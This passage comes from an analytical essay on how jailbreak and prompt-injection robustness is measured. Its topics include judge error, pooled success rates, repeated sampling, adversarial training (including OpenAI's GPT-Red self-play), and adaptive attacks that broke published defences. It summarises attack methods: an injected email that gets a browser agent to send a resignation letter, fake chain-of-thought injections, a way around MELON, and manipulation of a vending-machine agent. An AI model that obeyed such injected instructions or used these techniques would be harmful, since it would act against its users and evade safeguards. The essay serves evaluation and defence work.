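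The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. If the graders missed 23.6% of successes evenly, a jailbreak would actually have to work on about 98% of the requests to reach the 75% threshold.

### When errors raise the rate and when they lower it

Whether a judge overcounts or undercounts depends partly on the model under test. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers. Let $t$ be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as

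$$\text{measured rate} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Take a judge with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$. If half of a model's answers are harmful, the measured rate is 42.5%, which is too low. If only 2% are harmful, the measured rate is 6.5%, more than three times the truth. With so few harmful answers, the false alarms outnumber the real successes. The errors cancel out when

$$\alpha = \frac{f}{f + (1-t)},$$

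which is 20% for this judge. Since new models from the leading companies usually have low success rates, false alarms are a particular danger in their reports. A measured rate of 2% could consist entirely of errors if the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in fifty.

The judge's error rates can also differ between models, which makes comparisons unreliable even when the same judge grades every model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each produce harmful answers half the time, and the judge grades about 80% of each model's answers correctly. Its mistakes are mostly missed harmful answers for one model and mostly false alarms for the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

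Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, gathering 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance. For plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1's answers and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

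These results are less damning than they sound, because Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removes most plain refusals, which almost any judge can recognise. The coin-flip result applies to the doubtful cases that remain, although with a strong model those cases may determine the whole percentage.

Gao and Schwinn's team both suggest multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. This removes the expected false alarms but doesn't correct for harmful answers the judge misses. The precision also has to be measured on the same kind of answers as those being graded.

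### Panels of judges

Some testers use several judges and a voting rule. In Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a fast scoring model first rated the replies during each attack. Five models from five companies then re-examined every attempt the scorer had flagged, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of the five agreed.

The second stage changed the results a great deal. In iterative refinement, an attacker model rewrites its prompt after each refusal. When this attack was used against Claude Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the attempts that the scorer had flagged. The panel put the attack's success rate at 7.7%, which implies that the scorer alone would have put it at about 49%. For tree search, the success rate was 8.5% with the panel and would have been about 16% with the scorer alone. Iterative refinement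 therefore looks slightly less effective than tree search with the panel, but would have looked about three times as effective with the scorer alone.

The judges varied in strictness. Out of 6,840 flagged attempts, GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash called 20.0% harmful. The number of votes required therefore matters too. Franco published the success rates under every voting rule, for the two attack families that all three of the Claude models faced:

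| Model | One vote needed | Two votes | Three votes | Four votes | All five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.4% | 9.9% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Fable 5 | 4.5% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.9% | 9.8% | 9.4% | 8.2% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 performs best under every rule. Opus 4.8 is the weakest model when the rule requires one or two votes, and Fable 5.1 is the weakest when it requires three or more. The steep drop in the last column is expected because that rule gives the strictest judge a veto.

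A panel of this kind can throw out false alarms, but it can't recover harmful answers that the scorer missed, because it reviews only the answers the scorer flagged. Franco therefore treats the published rates as lower bounds. Judges may also make the same mistakes as each other. Schwinn and colleagues found some requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously but were regularly wrong by human standards.

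Human graders also disagree. Maple and colleagues had nine reviewers grade the same 40 answers. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.63 for whether the answer gave practical help and 0.54 for whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable. A single reviewer then graded each of the remaining answers in a set of 859.

In most hazard categories, Maple and colleagues count an answer as a violation if it gets the top score on either question. If an answer warmly approves of a crime but doesn't explain how to commit it, they would therefore count the attack as successful, while Liu and colleagues would count it as failed.

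### The average over attacks

Suppose a test covers $m$ attack families. Family $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of all attempts and succeeds at a rate $s_i$. The overall success rate is then a weighted average:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, s_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i = 1.$$

The tester sets the weights, often just by generating more prompts for attacks that are easy to run. An attacker who knows which family works best can use only that family and succeed at the rate $\max_i s_i$. The average is never higher than this rate and is usually much lower.

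In Franco's results for Opus 4.8, the static templates account for most of the attempts because Franco applied all six to each of the 7,826 requests but used persuasion and tree search once per request.

| Attack family | Successes / attempts | Success rate $s_i$ | Weight $w_i$ | Contribution $w_i s_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static templates | 80 / 46,956 | 0.17% | 70.1% | 0.12 points |
| Persuasion | 235 / 7,826 | 3.00% | 11.7% | 0.35 points |
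| Iterative refinement | 333 / 4,346 | 7.66% | 6.5% | 0.50 points |
| Tree search | 667 / 7,826 | 8.52% | 11.7% | 1.00 points |
| All attempts | 1,315 / 66,954 | 1.96% | 100% | 1.96 points |

The attacks succeeded about 2.0% of the time when pooled, while tree search alone succeeded 8.5% of the time. Franco reports each attack family separately and doesn't publish the pooled rate, but a company could publish only the pooled rate without saying anything false.

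The result depends on the weights. If each family counted equally, the average would be 4.8%. If Franco had added six more templates that worked as badly as the first six, the test would have looked more thorough and the pooled rate would have fallen to 1.2%, even though the model would have been no safer.

Even 8.5% understates the success rate of an attacker who can choose a different attack family for each request. On cybersecurity requests, iterative refinement succeeded 18.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, and tree search succeeded 11.4% of the time. An attacker who tried every family in turn would have succeeded on at least 8.5% of all requests, and on as many as 16.8% if no two families succeeded on the same request.

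Averaging over hazards also hides differences. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers in 8.2% of attempts across the two attack families it faced, but in 45.6% of the attempts involving psychological manipulation.

The leaderboard by Timm and colleagues shows how much a skilled choice of attacks can change a result. Their jailbreaks combine techniques from a pool of 67, mostly adapted from public sources. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 from the same pool. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6.3%) and 385 of the red-teamer's (77%) were universal jailbreaks. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%.

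The red-teamer needed only general experience of which techniques tend to work, and had not tailored the combinations to either model. Many attackers could gain that experience from public forums.

### Comparing three Claude models

Pooled rates are especially misleading when the models faced different attacks. Franco's four attack families together succeeded against Fable 5 in 620 of 66,374 attempts, or 0.9%, while tree search alone succeeded 5.0% of the time. Fable 5.1 faced only tree search and persuasion, and its pooled rate was 8.2%, which makes it look almost nine times as vulnerable as Fable 5. On those two families alone, it was three times as vulnerable. The gap is smaller because this comparison excludes the thousands of failed template attacks that lowered Fable 5's average.

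Franco rightly limits the three-way comparison to these two families, but it is still unclear what the models were doing when they resisted. Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of the attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in 56.1%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so a model that often returns nothing gets a lower attack success rate.

Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 disappears. For persuasion, the gaps remain, with success rates of 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% against the same three models. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion. This fits the data, although the attempts that got a reply may not be equally difficult for each model.

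An empty reply protects against harm as well as a written refusal does, but nobody can tell where the empty replies came from. Franco reached the models through a hosted gateway and says the study doesn't model production safeguards such as output filters, but also describes the models in the conclusion as tested in "hardened configurations". Anthropic surrounds Fable 5 with safety classifiers, so some of the empty replies could be cases where a classifier blocked the output and the model itself didn't refuse. If so, the 5.0% measures the model and its safeguards together and can't serve as a figure for the model alone.

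Other limits affect particular comparisons:

- **Partial runs.** Iterative refinement covered 38 of the 55 subcategories of harm for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a technical fault stopped the run. Franco abandoned it for Fable 5.1 because of the cost. The 7.7% for Opus 4.8 therefore comes from a different selection of requests than the 8.5% for tree search.
- **A new attacker.** The newer attacker model that Franco used against Fable 5.1 also scored the replies during the tree search. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates more evenly than they rose, but regards only the direction of the difference as defensible. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, and Franco hasn't done that.
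- **Little human checking.** Franco read small samples of the confirmed answers and found no systematic overcounting, but no one has audited the results for all three models at scale.

The fiftyfold difference between the results of static and adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8 is too large for these problems to explain, and the same attacker model and panel produced both results. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 is much less certain.

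### Repeated attempts

An attack that works 0.5% of the time has about a 39% chance ($1 - 0.995^{100}$) of working at least once in 100 independent tries. Many evaluations don't use repeated tries. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* that most of them look only at the single answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next word. Deployed chatbots usually pick words with some randomness, so a user who asks again can get a different answer.

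Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%, but the first had taken 392 samples per request and the second only one. In their own experiment, they sent 160 plain requests, without jailbreaks, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best of them on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeated sampling seems to raise the success rate substantially even without a jailbreak.

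The 39% figure assumes that tries are independent, which real tries rarely are. One reason is that requests differ in difficulty. Suppose one request in twenty has a 10% chance of success per try, and the others have no chance. The average is still 0.5% per try, but after 100 tries the attacker will have succeeded on nearly all the vulnerable requests and none of the rest, so the success rate is about 5%.

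*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a way to allow for this. Each request gets its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which a tester can estimate from a few tries per request. The expected share of requests that give way within $N$ tries is then

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{B}(a,\, b+N)}{\mathrm{B}(a,\, b)},$$

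where $\mathrm{B}$ is the beta function. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 9.95$, the average is again 0.5% per try, and 100 tries succeed on about 11.5% of requests. Whenever requests differ in difficulty, compounding the average rate overstates the result.

Other kinds of dependence between tries can make the formula's prediction too low or too high. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better on later tries than the formula predicts. A provider that notices a run of suspicious requests can suspend the account, which ends the tries. In Franco's tree searches against the two Fable models, slightly more than half of the successes came at the first of three steps, which suggests that the easy requests succeeded early and further searching added less.

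Judge errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, an attack that never works will still appear to succeed on about 63% of requests after 100 tries each. Schwinn and colleagues saw this with Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request. In one comparison, its success rate fell from the highest of the attacks they tested to the lowest once they corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

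*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack on a request as successful only if every try works. A jailbreak that works 90% of the time per try would almost certainly work at least once in ten tries, but it would work all ten times only about 35% of the time. The stricter measure matters more for somebody who needs dependable help through a long project, while one success is enough for somebody who wants a single dangerous recipe.

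### What a confidence interval leaves out

Careful testers publish a confidence interval with each rate. For the pooled results on Opus 4.8, a standard 95% interval runs from about 1.9% to 2.1%, but none of the four attack families has a success rate in that range. The interval estimates how much the pooled rate might change if Franco repeated the test with the same mix of attacks and new requests of the same kind, not whether that mix is sensible.

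The interval for tree search alone, about 7.9% to 9.1%, is more useful because it describes something an attacker might do, but calculating it still means treating the judges' verdicts as correct. Chouldechova and colleagues stress the difference between sampling variation and systematic mismeasurement. A larger test reduces only sampling variation, so ten times as many requests would narrow the interval without correcting a judge's bias.

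When every attack fails, testers can use a simple rule. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent tries is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeds, one can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%. This holds only if the attempts are a random sample of the attacks in question.

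Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among the 1,000 random combinations or the 500 that the red-teamer chose. Both models resisted these techniques far better than Grok 4.5 did. But an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the random combinations are a fair sample, then by the rule of three there could still be up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks in every 100 million combinations.

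The bound also covers only the attacks in the pool. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they plan to add in later versions. Testing more static combinations would tighten the bound for those combinations but provide no information about tree search, which got harmful answers from Fable 5 on 5% of Franco's requests.

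## Why known attacks are the easiest to resist

The stock jailbreak templates in Franco's study almost never worked on Anthropic's models, while adaptive attacks worked far more often. Part of the difference is that adaptive attacks take more effort, but developers have also had time to deal with the older attacks. They may have trained the model on these attacks, patched the weaknesses they exposed, or chosen them as test prompts because they beat an earlier model. The model may also have learned to recognize the usual format of a jailbreak without getting better at recognizing harm. Any of these can raise a test score more than it improves resistance to new attacks.

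### Attacks the model trained on

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The OpenAI paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual collections of attacks are small, so a model can quickly overfit to them. It then resists the patterns in the collection but remains vulnerable to an attacker who changes approach. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes the same weakness in defences whose training examples cover too few attack strategies.

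Suppose a model gives in to 1% of attacks that resemble its training data and 30% of those that don't. If nine in ten test prompts resemble the training data, the measured attack success rate is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 3.9\%.$$

An attacker with a new method would succeed 30% of the time.

Readers can see the problem if the company reports the two rates separately and says which attack sources it used in training. "Held-out" can mean several things. New prompts from an attacker that also supplied training data are a weak check because they may follow the same patterns as the training prompts. Prompts from a different attacker are a better check, and prompts from an attack family that never appeared in training are better still. Half of the static prompts for GPT-6 Astra came from a held-out attacker, but OpenAI published only the combined result.

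### Patched jailbreaks

In December 2025, an automated attacker at OpenAI found a new class of prompt injections against the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, the company's web browser. In an example from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker plants an email with instructions to send the user's boss a resignation letter. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks of this class, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and sent the update to all users.

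Patching the agent was the right response, but the resignation email, which had been evidence of how the agent handles attacks its developers hadn't foreseen, is now only a *regression test*, a check that a fixed fault hasn't come back. If testers find 40 jailbreaks and engineers patch them all, the system will score 100% on those 40 regardless of how many others still work.

A reader needs the dates on which the company found and patched each attack to tell the two apart. Knowing how much effort the next successful attack took also helps. If red-teamers need longer each time, the patches are probably doing more than blocking individual prompts. Rewording the patched attacks is another check, because a narrow patch will fail on close variants. In Astra's case, the fixes apparently also blocked variations on the old attacks, but nothing more, since only new techniques still produced exploits.

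### Prompts that beat the last model

OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks, like Astra's fixed jailbreak set, from its older models' weaknesses. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI explains that it built this set of difficult conversations around cases where existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. Such a test puts the older model at a disadvantage in any comparison.

Some of the disadvantage is bad luck, since an attack can work once and fail the next time. Let $p$ be an attack's chance of working on any one try, and suppose a tester keeps only the attacks that worked on a single try against the old model. Against a second, identical model, the kept attacks have an expected success rate of

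$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

If half of the original attacks have a success probability of $p = 0.9$ and half have $p = 0.1$, the attacks the tester kept have an expected success rate of 82% when rerun on the same model. The old model's recorded rate is 100%, because the tester threw away every attack that failed. A "new" model identical to the old one therefore looks 18 points better. Rerunning the old model on the finished set removes this error.

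A second run doesn't help when attacks exploit one model's particular weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight, where they didn't always work. An attack set written to beat one model will therefore tend to be harder for that model than for another equally robust model.

A fair comparison of two models lets the same attackers search for new attacks against each, with the same budget. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. With 150 tries per scenario, their strongest attacker failed in 34% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 87% against Gemini 4 Argon. The attacker started with strategies that had worked on an older Gemini, but in a separate test on 3.8 Flash, removing them changed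 the result by only one point. Selecting strategies that worked on an older model therefore can't explain much of the gap, so Argon is harder to attack.

### Recognising the wrapper

Xu and colleagues observe that most jailbreaks still depend on strategies designed by people, which tend to reuse fixed patterns and are therefore easier to detect. Training on these jailbreaks can teach a model to refuse any prompt with a certain kind of story or formatting, whatever the request inside.

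An ordinary jailbreak test can't detect this. In the tart example, one model might refuse because it recognises the forbidden recipe, while another refuses any story about a pastry cook. The test would record a refusal from both.

| Request | Model that recognises the recipe | Model that recognises the story |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden recipe in the familiar story | Refuses | Refuses |
| Permitted recipe in the familiar story | Answers | Refuses |
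| Forbidden recipe in unfamiliar wording | Refuses | Answers |

A jailbreak test usually covers only the first row, where both models get full marks. Testers could add the second row with little extra work by putting harmless requests into the existing attacks. This would also help explain the odd cases of systems that give safer answers under attack than without it.

Separate detectors have the same difficulty. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful prompt injections didn't look harmful or openly try to override the user's instructions. A detector could catch them only by also flagging many more harmless texts, and the detectors in the study already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

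An agent should ignore instructions in a web page or a tool's output, even harmless ones, because they don't come from the user. Most prompt injection tests use plainly malicious instructions, however, so an agent may pass only because it recognises the malice. Kurakin and colleagues therefore used harmless goals. In one of their scenarios, a user books a tutoring session, and the injected instruction is to record blood pressure readings. Individually harmless actions can also add up to an attack. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine jobs, but together they amount to ransomware.

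### How GPT-Red works

OpenAI's GPT-Red is a model trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. OpenAI uses it both to generate attacks for training and to test the models trained on them, so its record shows how much adversarial training can achieve and how hard the results are to interpret.

Its training method is *self-play*, in which an attacker and several defender models practise against each other and all of them improve. Wallace and colleagues describe each round in seven steps:

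1. The system picks a task for the defender, such as research or coding, and chooses which defender will do it.
2. It picks a place where the attacker may write, such as a search result, and a goal, such as deleting files or leaking a secret key.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises. It can repeat this before submitting a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider couldn't carry out, and these earn no reward.
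5. The system inserts the final attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, updates both models.

As the defenders learn to block one approach, the attacker has to find another. Early in training, GPT-Red mostly used crude commands telling the defenders to ignore previous instructions. Later it discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate a defender's private reasoning so closely that the defender treats the planted text as its own.

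The researchers used several defenders because, in early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, which would have given the defender little variety to train on.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against models up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Weaker precursors had already supplied attacks for earlier models.

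### GPT-Red against human attackers

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated the scenarios from a 2025 public prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

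Special training accounts for only part of GPT-Red's lead over the humans. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote one attack per scenario without testing it. It did considerably better when it could test its drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still.

The comparison also used scenarios fixed in advance, so it didn't measure the ability to think of new situations or classes of attack. Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that GPT-Red isn't universally better than human red-teamers, who may think of some that it never considers. But GPT-Red can handle at least some unfamiliar systems. After practising in simulation, it attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

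### What GPT-5.6's resistance shows

OpenAI's headline result is that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Other tests gave a wider range of results.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the recreated competition | Under 4% succeeded |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 95.9% resisted, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
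| Held-out sets of indirect injections | Between 50% and 89% resisted |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 100% resisted |

To create the held-out sets, the researchers sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in these sets, which is evidence that the training generalised. But it failed hundreds of times more often than the headline rate of 0.05%, even allowing for some mislabelled cases and the deliberate choice of the strongest attacks. The headline rate alone is therefore a very misleading guide to how GPT-5.6 handles attacks outside its training.

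GPT-Red's attack in the recreated competition is adaptive because it revises its attempts based on GPT-5.6's replies. But GPT-Red learned its methods against older models, and GPT-5.6 then trained on those methods. GPT-Red's low success rate could mean that GPT-5.6 is robust in general or that it resists only the kinds of attack it trained on. Retraining GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 would help to separate the two explanations. If a short period of extra training restored much of GPT-Red's success, the 0.05% rate would be due in large part to GPT-5.6's training on the earlier methods.

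Outside evidence is fairly reassuring on indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan's 27% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts is equivalent to about 2% per attempt if the attempts were independent. That is in line with OpenAI's "under 4%", although the attacks and safeguards differed.

Sol strongly resisted injected instructions, but that resistance clearly did not extend to users who asked for dangerous help themselves. It refused 5.8% of high-risk biology jailbreaks, though this figure exaggerates its weakness. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations, and images.

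### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who could respond to each one. The defences fall into four groups. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on attacks, some use a separate detector, and some rely on information that the attacker supposedly lacks.

The attacks all follow the same loop of proposing prompts, scoring the results and using the best prompts to produce new ones. The researchers ran this loop with gradients, reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model mutates promising prompts. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the automated method they thought most likely to work.

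| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
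| MetaSecAlign | Trains agents against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's published rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with static attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on the same benchmark's static attacks. The original measurements were therefore probably accurate for the attacks they used.

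The result for MELON shows how adapting to a defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent normally, then again with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool outputs. If both runs take the same action, an injected instruction must have caused it. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that applies only in the first run.

Nasr and colleagues showed that the near-zero figures were wrong as estimates of worst-case robustness, but their own success rates don't predict how often real attackers will get through. They assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, and they fed the detectors' confidence scores back to the automated attacker. An ordinary user doesn't get those scores and may lose their account before finding a working attack.

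Human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Nine months later, GPT-Red beat human competitors by a wide margin. Automated attacks therefore seem to have improved quickly, although the two studies used different targets and counted human success differently.

### An earlier lesson from image classifiers

Image recognition researchers had already encountered this problem. An *adversarial example* is a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find these alterations by following the gradient, which measures how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error.

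*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven worked by making the gradient useless, which stopped the standard attacks but left the classifier just as easy to fool. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly by approximating the missing gradients. One of the other two defences trained the classifier on new adversarial examples found throughout training, and the claims made for it held up.

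By 2020, nearly all researchers who proposed a defence tested it with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They found that researchers commonly reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one, so they were testing the new defence against an attack that was already known.

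Adversarial training has held up better than most alternatives, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it reduces accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't transfer across threat models. GPT-5.6's uneven results on prompt injections and jailbreaks look like a similar failure to transfer.

### Newer defences and stronger attackers

Some researchers have since become more careful about what they claim. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection and limits its robustness claims to static attacks. It also tests an adaptive attacker trained by reinforcement learning, but in most configurations the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not report this as a success for the defence, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness." The broken gradients of 2018 had stopped attacks in a similar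 way.

Other tests found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks than Nasr and colleagues did. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares the strongest attacks of each type on a range of defences. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on a Llama model the gap was 11.5 points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had looked strong on static tests, reached adaptive success rates of up to 50%, well below the 71% to 96% in the earlier study. How much static tests overstate robustness therefore depends heavily on the attacker and the model.

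Circuit Breakers, by contrast, has failed more than once. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a separate attack by Schwinn and Geisler that also succeeded 100% of the time. But that attack altered the model's numerical representation of the input, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do.

Two newer approaches did better. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender against each other, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. The resulting model resisted both fixed prompts and adaptive attacks better than the models it was compared with, though adaptive attacks generally still broke it more easily. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets through nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary program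 code that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This probably works because the developer knows exactly which secrets to look for, whereas nobody could list every sentence that might help someone build a weapon.

The newest models resist many of the adaptive attacks of 2025 as well. Kurakin and colleagues describe earlier attacks written by language models as mostly saturated, and recent Gemini models give in to fewer than 1% of attacks that human competitors wrote for other models. The researchers then built a stronger attacker, in which 16 agents search together and share notes. Against Gemini 4 Argon with its external defences switched off, the outcome depended on which model ran the agents:

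| Model running the attack | Tries per scenario | Scenarios in which Argon resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash | 150 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 66% |

A tester with only the three Flash models would have reported a perfect score from a fully adaptive test. Letting the attacker learn across scenarios, much as real attackers share what works, mattered even more. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon in 35% of scenarios when Argon had no stored strategies, but in only 5% when Argon could save each success and reuse it in later scenarios.

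### When a good score misleads

Tests on known attacks are still necessary. Safety training for a new model can undo earlier fixes, and a company might not notice unless it reruns old attacks. OpenAI reported such a decline in GPT-6.2. Known attacks also matter because many people who try to misuse a model probably copy them. Nasr and colleagues broke all four detectors they tested, but still recommend using detectors as one component of a defence because detectors block some unsophisticated attacks.

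The copying argument supports testing with recent attacks more than with old ones. People who copy jailbreaks look for ones that currently work, so they will switch to a new method once it becomes public, and a test of last year's methods will no longer represent even them. The argument also matters less for the worst hazards. If 95% of attackers copy methods that work 0.2% of the time and the other 5% use new ones that work 10% of the time, the average success rate is about 0.7%. That average is useful for estimating total fraud, but for biological weapons, the main worry is the 5%.

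A good score on known attacks overstates robustness when the company uses it to support a claim about new attacks and the test attacks share a source with the training data or the patches. Comparing a new model with an older one on attacks chosen because they beat the older one has a similar effect. These conditions don't show how large the error is. In the studies above, the gap between static and adaptive results ranged from about 11 points to more than 90, so it would also be wrong to assume that a good score is worthless.

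The objection is much weaker when an independent attacker, whose methods weren't used in training, searches for attacks that work on the finished model with a stated budget. It helps if the company reports that result separately, as OpenAI does with Astra's multi-turn test. The objection doesn't apply to a company that claims only to have blocked particular attacks.

A bad score on known attacks is easier to interpret than a good one. If a jailbreak that has been public for a year still works on a model, the model is vulnerable whichever other attacks the evaluation covered, because anybody can copy that jailbreak.

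## Requests rewritten in another style

A *stylistic attack* rewrites a harmful request in another form, such as verse, without changing what it asks for. In the tart example, the tester would ask for the forbidden recipe in rhyming couplets about a pastry cook's morning. The attack takes a single message and requires no knowledge of the target. It also tests whether a model has learned to recognise harm or only common jailbreak formats, which rarely include verse.

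### Abilities that reach further than refusals

The standard explanation for these attacks is *mismatched generalisation*, a term from a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. A model's initial training covers many styles of writing, while most of the examples in its safety training look like plain requests. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for several older attacks, including encoded text, translation into languages with little training data, and harmful requests disguised in scientific language.

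Wei and colleagues also described *competing objectives*, where the attacker sets a task that conflicts with refusing, such as continuing a story or analysing a text. Many attacks combine this with mismatched generalisation. Changing only the style of a request would use mismatched generalisation alone, but few published attacks do only that.

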